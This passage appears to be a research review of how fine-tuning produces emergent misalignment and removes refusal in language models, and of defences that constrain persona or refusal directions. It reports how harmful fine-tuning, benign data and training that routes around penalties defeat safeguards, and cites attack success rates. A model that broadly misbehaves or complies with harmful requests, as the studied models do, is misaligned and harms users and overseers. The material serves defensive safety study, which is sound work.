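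| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

In the two-dimensional example, a large enough dose would prevent the trait. It may not have done so in practice because a single direction at a single layer supplies only part of what the data reward, and fine-tuning still changes the weights to supply the rest. That would be another case of incomplete coverage. However, these datasets teach the trait directly, so it should be harder to prevent than emergent misalignment, which is a side effect.

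Steering also changed refusal. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, and steering with the hallucination direction reversed most of this. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of requests answered harmfully fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model, and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the larger one. Most of the change came at steering strengths that left hallucination above 96%, so the direction affected refusal more than the trait it was named after. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and the three safety tests gave conflicting results on whether it made the models safer. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that holding or shifting a "persona" direction can change behaviour with no obvious connection to the persona.

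### When fine-tuning doesn't use the persona

Some fine-tuning seems to bypass the persona without any constraint. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA on insecure code produced misalignment and full fine-tuning did not. They also varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many numbers training can adjust:

| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Alignment of internal change with the persona (cosine) |
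|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | – | −0.10 |

As the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, misalignment fell and the share of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's view that the persona is a shortcut for a small LoRA, and that with more capacity, training can build the coding skill directly.

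Three further results from full fine-tuning fit this explanation:

- Misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint, so training did not first strengthen the persona and then suppress it.
- Strengthening the persona in the finished model barely changed the training loss, whereas it had lowered the loss noticeably at the start.
- Penalising the size of the weight changes didn't bring the misalignment back, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code.

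We can learn little about insecure code from the movement away from the persona, because full fine-tuning on secure code caused almost as much movement.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt therefore add a second factor, the distance between the narrow task and general misconduct. Bad medical advice is close enough that learning it leads to broad misalignment whatever the method. Insecure code is further away and leads to broad misalignment only when limited capacity makes the persona a useful shortcut.

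How openly harmful the data are doesn't explain the difference. Another rater scored four datasets for this, and the most openly harmful, extreme-sports advice, caused less misalignment than medical or financial advice. A better guide was how strongly the training loss of the fine-tuned model depended on the persona direction:

| Dataset | Rated harmfulness | Dependence of loss on persona | Misaligned answers |
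|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The last two columns rank the datasets in the same order, but there are only four datasets, and the researchers measured the dependence after training had finished. Their direct measure of distance only weakly separated code from medical advice. So for now, "distance" mostly describes the difference it is supposed to explain.

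The effect of capacity also varies between studies. Drake and Eberstadt found little misalignment from insecure code at any LoRA rank in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. But *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that misalignment rose steadily as the rank increased from 4 to 128. Full fine-tuning in that study produced misalignment rates of 17% to 37% in all 24 harmful conditions. Each study compared ranks using a single seed. OpenAI's full fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code also caused emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt can explain this only by supposing that code lies closer to misconduct in that model.

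If full fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't strengthen the persona, a constraint that prevents such strengthening won't help. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice is harder to judge. Drake and Eberstadt broke the weight change from that training into components, then started with the strongest and gradually added the rest. Misalignment increased steadily and approached its full level only after they had included many components. The misalignment therefore seems to be distributed across them. But Soligo and colleagues produced misalignment from bad medical advice with rank-1 adapters, so the behaviour doesn't require such a spread-out change. Full fine-tuning may spread the change over many components only because nothing prevents it.

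### Blocking the persona in the weights

Nadaf's experiments on weights show the same difference between a behaviour and the changes that produce it. He removed the persona direction from the training gradients, rather than from the residual stream, so that weight updates could not write along it. He applied this filter to LoRA adapters on the two matrices in each layer that add output to the residual stream. The trained model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the filter, and followed the narrow training about as often (0.819 against 0.801).

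The persona coordinate can rise even if no weight update writes to it directly. Suppose a frozen part of the model adds 2 units of persona for every unit of some other feature, such as carelessness. If fine-tuning makes an earlier layer produce 1.5 more units of carelessness, the persona coordinate rises by 3. Filtering the updates along the persona direction doesn't prevent this, but projecting the persona direction out of the residual stream does. An indirect rise like this is consistent with the rank-1 adapter that Soligo and colleagues trained, which wrote along a vector almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction.

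Nadaf also tried the reverse filter, which kept only the part of each update that lay along the persona directions. Misalignment fell to 11.5%, and the narrow score fell to 0.507. Updates restricted to a few persona directions can therefore still produce some misalignment. It is unclear whether they produce more than updates restricted to the same number of random directions would, because there was no such run for comparison.

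He then tried to remove misalignment by editing weights after training, in three ways:

1. **Separating character from ability.** He tried to remove the tendency to behave badly while keeping the ability to portray a bad author. The ability fell more than the tendency, though the difference was within the margin of error.
2. **Subtracting the persona from the weight change.** He removed the persona component from what fine-tuning had added to each of three misaligned models. It made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
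3. **Clearing the persona from the output weights.** He edited the weights so that they no longer wrote along the persona directions. Adding the persona back by steering produced misalignment at the same dose as before. When he extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had cleared.

The result of the dose test in the third experiment is not very surprising, because steering adds the persona directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited weights. The test shows that later layers still respond to the persona, which the edit was not designed to change. The persona also reappeared on extraction, which is better evidence that the edit failed to remove it.

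The three failures aren't independent, because all three edits relied on the assumption that the model's weights write along the same directions it uses to represent the persona. Nadaf found almost no overlap between those write directions and the misalignment direction. He measured the results by the probability the models assigned to fixed misaligned answers and didn't judge freely written ones. Fine-tuning did concentrate its changes in another small set of weight directions shared by the three misaligned models, but Nadaf constrained those only during training and never edited them afterwards. The failed edits therefore show that one way of finding the relevant weights doesn't work, but they are little evidence that misalignment has no compact basis in the weights.

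### How long training lasts

A constraint can also appear to work because training stops too soon. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion with both training seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters.

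The researchers saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one before misalignment appeared. Five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the coding skill. The other two had safe checkpoints with 75% and 87%, and the average across all seven was 93%. One DeepSeek run had learned 93.3% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment yet. Some of these checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned, because "safe" means only that the test found no significant difference.

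OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to checkpoints, so the researchers instead trained GPT-4o with a learning rate 0.03 times the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. For insecure code, training less can therefore achieve much of what a constraint on the persona does. To show that a constraint is useful, researchers should compare it with both early stopping and a full unconstrained run.

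By contrast, training on bad medical advice made all 12 models misaligned. The misalignment appeared early, and no safe checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between dangerous medical advice and the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. The test may therefore have partly measured the narrow behavior the models were trained on.

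If the persona were a shortcut for learning to write insecure code, it should appear while the model is learning that skill, but in these runs misalignment mostly came afterwards. The two studies used different models, so both patterns could be real. It is also possible that the persona begins to strengthen early but affects the answers only once it is strong enough.

A constraint that works in a short training run may also fail in a longer one. BLOCK-EM's penalty seems to have only delayed misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's projection run on insecure code made only one pass through the data, so it doesn't show whether the protection would last with more training.

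### Distributed values or missing directions?

Most of these failures are better explained by gaps in the constraints than by values spread throughout the network. Steering away failed because the weights could compensate for it. The weight-gradient filter left indirect routes open, and the later weight edits targeted directions that fine-tuning hardly used.

BLOCK-EM's failure comes closest to testing whether misalignment can use almost any direction equally well. Its penalty covered only 20 features out of tens of thousands, yet it blocked most of the misalignment during the first pass, and it took longer training to get around it. If almost any direction worked equally well, the penalty should have given little protection even during that first pass, and a second search should have found features about as strong as the first. The second set's average steering score was 14%, compared with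 24% for the first. This suggests that the number of effective directions is limited, though part of the drop could be because the second model had less misalignment for the features to remove.

Blocking the combined feature set slowed the return of misalignment, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not repeat the search to see how many more features a lasting block would need, so the number could be large. Blocking larger sets also tended to reduce performance on the narrow task, and combining them with a strong penalty could make training unstable. If misalignment depends on a few dozen directions, it would be feasible to block them all. If it depends on several hundred, it might be impossible to block them without also stopping the model from learning, even though they would still be a tiny part of the network.

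It is less clear whether misalignment from full fine-tuning is distributed or relies on a compact representation. Misalignment from bad medical advice depended on many components of the weight change, and projecting out one persona direction in a band of layers removed only about half of it from the finished model. Both results are consistent with distributed misalignment, but also with a compact representation that many different weight changes can activate.

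## Holding the refusal direction in place during harmful fine-tuning

Projecting out the refusal direction removes refusal, so a test of whether the direction protects a model has to keep the coordinate along it near its original value. Du and colleagues tried this with ProCon, a method that penalizes changes in that coordinate.

### Drift of the refusal direction

They first measured what ordinary fine-tuning does to the direction. They trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions, and extracted the refusal direction again at several checkpoints. If $r_0$ is the original direction at some layer and $r_t$ is the direction at checkpoint $t$, the cosine

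$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0 \cdot r_t}{\lVert r_0\rVert\,\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

starts at 1 and falls as the direction turns. It fell in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data. The later layers always showed strong drift.

ProCon keeps the original direction fixed and penalizes any change in an answer token's coordinate along it, using the penalty given earlier, $\alpha \sum |c - c_0|$. It doesn't act on this angle. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the models learned the reasoning task as well as without the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, they stayed safer but learned less.

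Because most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues also tried applying a strong penalty only at the start, then running the usual ten passes without it. The Llama models needed about four passes with the penalty, and Qwen2 needed about 16. Keeping a light penalty during the later passes did not consistently help. Du and colleagues think the start of training matters most because the loss is high then and the weight updates are large.

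### A hundred harmful examples

The harmful version of the experiment added 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests to Llama-2's training data. Some runs also included 1,000 safety examples. The model was then tested on six sets of harmful requests, two worded plainly and four worded as jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful unless the reply contained one of a list of harmless phrases.

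| Llama-2, with 100 harmful examples | Attack success | Blocked fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1% | – |
| No protection | 67.1% | 0 |
| Steady constraint | 56.0% | 0.18 |
| Strong early constraint | 39.8% | 0.45 |
| Safety data only | 46.4% | 0.34 |
| Safety data and steady constraint | 21.6% | 0.75 |
| Safety data and strong early constraint | 15.2% | 0.85 |

(The paper's text credits the early constraint with the same 11-point gain as the steady one, but its table shows a gain of 27 points.)

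The best result, 15.2%, is due in good part to the safety data, which on its own blocked a third of the damage. The strong early constraint lowered attack success by 27 points without safety data and by 31 points with it, so the two effects are roughly additive.

The steady constraint, by contrast, lowered attack success by 11 points alone and by 25 points alongside safety data. One likely reason for the larger drop with safety data is that the penalty acts only on the text in the training set. Without the safety data, that text contains almost no refusals, so the penalty mostly holds the coordinate in place on answers to ordinary questions. The 1,000 safety examples let it act on refusals too. If so, part of the gain that seems to come from the safety data comes from the constraint working as intended.

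### Most of the damage came from the benign data

Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the same mixture without the harmful examples had already raised attack success to 61.2%. The 100 harmful examples added only six points, so the table above is mainly about damage from benign data. The harmful examples show up much more clearly on the plainly worded requests of AdvBench, a standard test set. Here GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful):

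| Llama-2, AdvBench | Benign data only | With 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| No protection | 2.02 | 3.42 |
| Steady constraint | 1.45 | 3.58 |
| Strong early constraint | 1.14 | 2.72 |
| Safety data only | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Safety data and strong early constraint | 1.04 | 1.58 |

With benign data, the strong early constraint blocked 89% of the rise in harmfulness. When the data included harmful examples, it blocked 29%, and the steady constraint blocked nothing. When safety data were also included, adding the constraint helped little on these plainly worded requests, and its large contribution to the average came mostly from the jailbreaks. On the other plainly worded test set, the early constraint blocked more, about half of the rise, but safety data alone again blocked more than the constraint did.

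This fits the expectation that harmful fine-tuning is harder to block, because harmful examples reward the model for complying and the penalty has to counteract that reward.

The form of the penalty may also contribute to the poor result. Du and colleagues extract the refusal direction at the last token of the request, where the model is about to choose its first word, but they apply the penalty only at the tokens of the answer. When the training answer complies with a harmful request, the original model's coordinate along the refusal direction may already be low as it reads that answer, in which case holding the coordinate at that value would do nothing to preserve refusal.

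The benign results cover all three models:

| Benign data, blocked fraction | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady constraint | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Strong early constraint | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Safety data and strong early constraint | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.03 |

Reasoning scores stayed within about a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning in every case, so the constrained models had still learned. Penalising only the last layer worked less well than penalising all of them. In Llama-2, it left attack success at 48.3%, compared with 28.8% for all layers.

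These experiments didn't test a penalty on a random direction, so some of the protection could come simply from a gentler start to training. SWAT, a rival method that doesn't use the refusal direction, offers a rough comparison. It also treats the early phase of training differently, shifting more of the learning onto parts of the network that its designers found to be robust. With benign data, attack success in Llama-3 was lower with SWAT (31.4%) than with ProCon's strong early constraint (37.9%). ProCon did better than SWAT in Llama-2 and much better in Qwen2. The refusal direction therefore probably matters, but these results can't show how much of the protection depends on it.

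### Constraining several refusal directions

Asif and Amiri constrain a subspace of several refusal directions at each chosen layer. Their method, RefusalGuard, also changes how the model learns. It freezes all the original weights and trains small modules that edit the residual stream as it passes. If $\delta$ is the edit that a module makes and $P$ projects onto the refusal subspace, the training loss is

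$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum \lVert P\delta \rVert^2 .$$

So this is a real constraint on refusal directions during training, although a soft one.

One experiment compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA by fine-tuning several models on only ten harmful examples. With LoRA, attack success on AdvBench rose to 70.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 69.0% in Gemma-2-9B. With RefusalGuard, it was about 1% in both. But LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits activations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RefusalGuard's penalty from the effect of the different training method.

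A fairer comparison uses the same editing modules with and without the penalty. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 7% before training and 41% after training with $\lambda = 0$. Training with $\lambda = 0.10$ gave 12%, and $\lambda = 0.50$ gave 7%, for blocked fractions of 0.85 and 1.00. A general usefulness score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9% as $\lambda$ increased.

If this result holds up, constraining a subspace works far better than ProCon's single direction. But Asif and Amiri don't specify the training data for this comparison, and the figures don't match their main results, in which RefusalGuard brought attack success on Llama-3.1-8B down to 2% or less. They also didn't compare against a random subspace of the same size. They don't report whether the protected models learned the ten harmful examples, and a model that learned nothing from them would also have stayed safe.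 After this training, the protected Llama model scored 67% on school mathematics problems and the LoRA model scored 76%. Ten harmful examples can't have taught the LoRA model mathematics, so the edits seem to have removed some of the protected model's ability.

The frozen weights may also make the penalty look more effective than it would be in ordinary fine-tuning. BLOCK-EM's penalty failed over longer runs because earlier layers learned to produce misalignment through directions the penalty didn't cover. RefusalGuard freezes the weights in those layers and trains only small editing modules. An edit could still affect the refusal direction in later layers, because the penalty covers only what the edit adds at its own layer and ignores how the frozen layers then transform it.

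Asif and Amiri's measurements help explain why one direction might be too few. In the original model, harmful requests activated four refusal directions almost equally, with average shares of the activity between 0.24 and 0.26. After unconstrained training, the first direction's share rose to 0.46 and the fourth's fell to 0.14, so a penalty on any one direction would have missed part of the change.

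### Constraining the answers instead

SafeHold protects refusal through the model's outputs and does not constrain its internal directions. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a method for companies that let customers fine-tune models for writing code. The company chooses eight harmful requests in advance, and the training loss at every update includes two extra terms for them. One keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply close to those of the original model. The other trains it to produce a complete, fixed refusal.

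The researchers trained five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for malicious code. Average attack success was 95.1% without protection and 23.1% with SafeHold. The original models had complied with 52.0% of these requests, so the blocked fraction is about 1.67. SafeHold therefore made the models refuse more often than they had before the harmful training. In effect, it repeatedly adds a little new safety training throughout the harmful training.

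Tian and colleagues also measured a harmfulness direction, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Undefended training turned it by 54.4° on average, and training with SafeHold turned it by 20.4°, even though nothing in SafeHold acts on this angle. This shows that protecting the model's answers can stabilise the direction. Finding drift alongside a loss of refusal, as Du and colleagues did, is therefore weak evidence that the drift caused the loss. Their penalty experiments are better evidence because they intervene on the coordinate.

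SafeHold's tests also suggest that protecting a direction measured at the end of the request may preserve the decision to refuse without stopping the model from producing harmful content a few words later. After one kind of harmful training, Tian and colleagues looked at 32 requests for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still assigned a probability above 0.9 to a refusal opening. In 22 of these cases, the model began by refusing but then produced harmful content. Average attack success was 61.7% when training used only the first token of the refusal, together with the first-token term, and 23.1% when training used the whole refusal.

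DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach to ProCon. It removes the refusal direction at random during safety training, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. This method strengthens a model before an attack and doesn't test what harmful fine-tuning changes. But if a model can learn to refuse without the direction, holding the direction in place may be neither the only way to protect refusal nor the best one.

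### What harmful fine-tuning leaves intact

Lee and colleagues studied the damage in the most detail. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, on up to 100 harmful examples. The models refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests before training and at most 6% after 100 examples.

The damaged models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. They measured how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.995. A classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84.

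Most of the ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues found that the base versions of three of the models, which had never had safety training, separated the same requests almost as well as the safety-trained versions, with scores of 0.907 to 0.944 against 0.946 to 0.976. The survival of this ability is therefore weak evidence that anything from safety training is left, and it doesn't show that the safety mechanism is intact and only its connection to the answer is broken.

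Training preserved the ranking, but in 49 of the 72 cases, the probe's original cut-off classified no more than 60% of requests correctly because the scores of harmful and harmless requests had shifted together. Suppose harmful requests originally score 5 and harmless ones 1, with a cut-off at 3. If training lowers these scores to 2 and −2, the gap is the same, but both now fall below the cut-off, so the probe classifies every request as harmless. Clamping a coordinate should prevent this kind of shift. However, moving the cut-off corrects only the probe, and Lee and colleagues didn't show that a similar correction would make the model refuse again.

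### Restoring the full state

Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models on the same text to find where refusal fails. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's whole residual-stream vector with the original model's, for the request and every token of the reply. The later layers kept all their changes from harmful training.

Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was at most 5% after replacing the vector at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and at least 90% at layer 18. Inserting the original model's state from a harmless request had almost no effect, so the content of the state mattered, not just the act of replacing it. The fine-tuned layers above layer 18 could still produce a refusal when given an undamaged state, so the damage seemed to be in earlier layers.

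Freezing the lower layers did not protect models during harmful fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and the corresponding layers in the other five models, then repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. All six models ended up refusing at most 3% of requests. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same result, so the failure doesn't depend on LoRA.

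With the lower layers frozen, training broke refusal in the upper layers instead, which had not happened in the first run. In the frozen Llama model, replacing the state at layers 18 to 24 no longer restored refusal, and recovery now required replacing it at layer 27 or 28. In the other models, the recovery point moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen part. Repairing a damaged model therefore shows where refusal broke in one training run, but doesn't show that it has to break there.

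The refusal counts slightly understate how much freezing the refusal direction helped. With the direction frozen, some answers repeated the harmful request and then said it was illegal, without explicitly refusing. Answers that neither refused nor gave harmful content rose from 7% to 30% of the total.

Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data:

| Llama-3.1-8B, training data | Refusal, all layers trained | Refusal, first 18 layers frozen |
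|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% |
| 100 examples, 5% harmful | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0–1% |

In the mixed runs, models with frozen lower layers learned the harmless task nearly as well as unfrozen models. Freezing the same number of upper layers preserved refusal much less, so refusal was easiest to damage through the lower layers. Training weakened refusal through other layers only when there was enough harmful data.

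RefusalGuard's near-perfect results came from fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples. Lee and colleagues' freeze also protected Llama at that number, but it had failed by 25. Nobody has shown whether protecting the refusal subspace would still work with 100.

### Restoring only the refusal direction

Replacing the whole state shows that a healthy vector at one layer is enough for refusal, but not how much of that vector the model needs. If harmful fine-tuning worked by lowering one coordinate, restoring that coordinate should restore refusal.

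In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues wrote the original refusal direction back into the damaged model over various ranges of layers, at four strengths and in two ways. This mostly failed to restore refusal. The best attempt raised the refusal rate to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one attempt raised it to 98%, but that model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, all of which the original had answered. Writing in the direction had made the model refuse almost indiscriminately, without restoring its ability to distinguish what it should refuse.

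They also tried deriving the direction from the data. They took the differences between the original and damaged states at one layer, found the single direction that accounted for most of them, and restored only the component along that direction.

| Model and layer | Whole state restored | Main direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 26 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
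| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The loss of refusal was close to a change along one direction in OLMo-2-13B, but not in Llama or Yi. At layer 18 of Llama, neither the main direction nor the rest of the vector restored much refusal by itself, although the two together restored nearly all of it. Refusal there seems to depend on several parts of the state at once.

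A weakness of the test is that the direction with the largest change needn't be the one that matters for refusal. In the Llama row for layer 26, the rest of the vector did far more than that direction. Some other single direction might have done better. Each figure also comes from one fine-tuned model and 40 requests.

The damage can be concentrated in the weights even where it is spread out in the activations. After short fine-tuning runs on four models, Lee and colleagues broke each weight change into components and deleted the two largest. This restored refusal to between 76% and 100%, while deleting two random components never brought it above 26%. The random components were smaller, so the comparison isn't quite fair. When Llama was trained for longer, refusal after the repair fell from 85% after one pass through the data to 34% after eight. The two largest components made up a growing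 share of the weight change, but the whole change more than tripled in size, and the remainder was presumably enough to stop the model refusing.

Lee and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows which defence is in use can defeat repairs that work against ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

### Does a protected subspace stay protected?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to damage safety even when the data is benign. It concerns directions in the space of the model's weights, not in the residual stream, but it addresses the same question of why training on a new task damages safety if safety depends on a small subspace unrelated to that task.

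Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$. Near the original model, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the model's answers on safety-related text respond to a small move in each direction. The theory assumes that a few directions have large values in $F$ and the rest have small ones. Those few form the sensitive subspace. A random update in a space of billions of dimensions would hardly touch it.

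Springer and colleagues argue that training doesn't stay random. Even if the first update avoids the sensitive subspace completely, later updates can turn towards it because the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move. They call the strength of this effect curvature coupling, $\gamma$. They prove that, early in training, movement into the subspace grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The loss of safety then grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest sensitivity within the subspace.

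A two-weight example shows where the fourth power comes from. Let safety depend only on the weight $b$, with a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, and let training change the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 + \gamma b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \gamma a .$$

Both weights start at zero, so $b$ doesn't move at first. But $a$ grows roughly as $t$, which makes $b$ grow roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$ and the safety loss as $\tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, it rises from about 0.125 at time 1 to about 2 at time 2.

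This argues strongly against leaving safety unprotected just because a task looks unrelated to it, but less strongly against constraints. In the example, resetting $b$ to zero after every update would prevent the damage entirely, however strong the coupling. Springer and colleagues nevertheless expect projections and gradient filters to fail, because these defences rely on a snapshot of the original model. That objection holds only if the sensitive directions move during training, so that a constraint built at the start protects directions that no longer matter and leaves the new ones free to change.

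The refusal direction does move during fine-tuning, at least in the residual stream. Du and colleagues saw it turn in every model they tested. Asif and Amiri measured how far their refusal subspace had moved from the original, with 0 meaning no movement. After 1,000 steps, it had moved 0.31 in unconstrained training and 0.11 with their penalty. Because the penalty slowed the movement but didn't stop it, a fixed subspace may offer less protection as training continues. Updating the subspace during training might help, but it could go wrong if the updated directions came from a model that had already lost some of its safety.

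These studies offer little empirical support for the fourth-power law. In Asif and Amiri's unconstrained run, attack success rose by four percentage points in the first 100 steps and by ten in the last 300, which is closer to steady growth than acceleration. But attack success isn't the quantity in the theorem, and the law covers only the beginning of training. Nor does the law describe harmful fine-tuning, where the examples push directly against refusal from the first update. In the two-weight example, a constant push $g$ on $b$ makes the safety loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda g^2 t^2$, so damage starts sooner and curvature isn't needed to explain it.

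### How far a single direction explains the loss of refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction can turn off refusal in a model that has not been harmfully fine-tuned. In OLMo-2-13B, harmful fine-tuning seems to work almost entirely by changing that same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has been studied more, this change accounts for well under half of the loss of refusal, judging by how little refusal returned when Lee and colleagues restored the direction.

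The training experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. ProCon's weak results on plainly worded harmful requests might mean that the model lost refusal through other directions, or only that the penalty was too soft and missed the token position that determines how the model begins its response. An exact clamp at that position would distinguish between these explanations, but neither Du and colleagues nor Asif and Amiri used one.

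A healthy state at a single middle layer was enough to restore refusal in all six of Lee and colleagues' models, and deleting two components of each weight change often repaired the damage from short training. The damage in any one run is therefore fairly compact, and refusal need not be spread evenly through the network. Refusal is hard to protect because harmful training can break it in more than one place, so blocking one place doesn't prevent training with enough examples from breaking it at another.

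## Does either direction matter for the other kind of fine-tuning?

The experiments so far constrained each direction during the kind of fine-tuning already linked to it. No published study appears to have constrained the persona direction during harmful fine-tuning or the refusal direction during narrow fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, knew of no earlier work on how steering a persona during training affects refusal, and their own experiment used neither harmful requests as training data nor a misaligned persona. ProCon constrained the refusal direction during ordinary and harmful fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have tried it on insecure code or bad advice.

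If blocking either direction protected a model against the other kind of fine-tuning, that would suggest that the two failures share a mechanism or that one controls the other. So far, the evidence is only indirect.

### One failure without the other

The most relevant behavioural comparison comes from the original study of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with *jailbroken* models, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied with such requests but were much less misaligned on unrelated questions than the insecure-code models, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions even though they still often refused harmful requests.

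This is fairly strong evidence that blocking the persona direction would do little during harmful fine-tuning. If training on compliance worked by strengthening a generally malicious character, that character should also have appeared in answers to innocent questions. But the jailbroken models did show some misalignment, so the persona may have strengthened a little. A persona too weak to affect the answer to a question about boredom could still be enough to make the model comply with a request for malware.

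There is more data on what narrow fine-tuning does to refusal. Domingues and colleagues measured both refusal and misaligned behaviour in their benchmark. They express the rise in misaligned behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a model that goes from 10% to 40% scores 30/90, or 33%. These are the averages over all 13 datasets:

| Model | Rise in misaligned behaviour | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
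|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57% | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 0.0 |

Two of the Gemma models became more misaligned while refusing slightly more often. This suggests that holding the refusal direction fixed would not prevent emergent misalignment, and it agrees with the finding by Rao and colleagues that misaligned models handled harmful requests much as before. The evidence is only moderate, because the three models that became most misaligned also lost the most refusals. Refusals of dangerous requests may also have changed more than the averages show, since many test questions concern things like factual accuracy, where a model has little reason to refuse.

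### Misalignment without safety training

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the refusal direction. They found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible to training on bad advice as the safety-trained version. OpenAI made this "helpful-only" model by removing safety-related requests and refusals from its training data, then rewarding it for answering every query. Before the training on bad advice, its misalignment score was 7%, which came from a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

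Base models, which have had no chat training, can also become misaligned. After Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, 21.3% of its answers were misaligned, close to the rate for the chat version. With good medical advice, the rate was below 1%. Schreiber and Goldstein also found emergent misalignment from insecure code in the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B, with one training run per model.

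So emergent misalignment doesn't require a model to lose a trained habit of refusing, but these results are weaker evidence about the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally. A model that never refuses may therefore still have a similar direction, and narrow fine-tuning could shift the model's activations along it.

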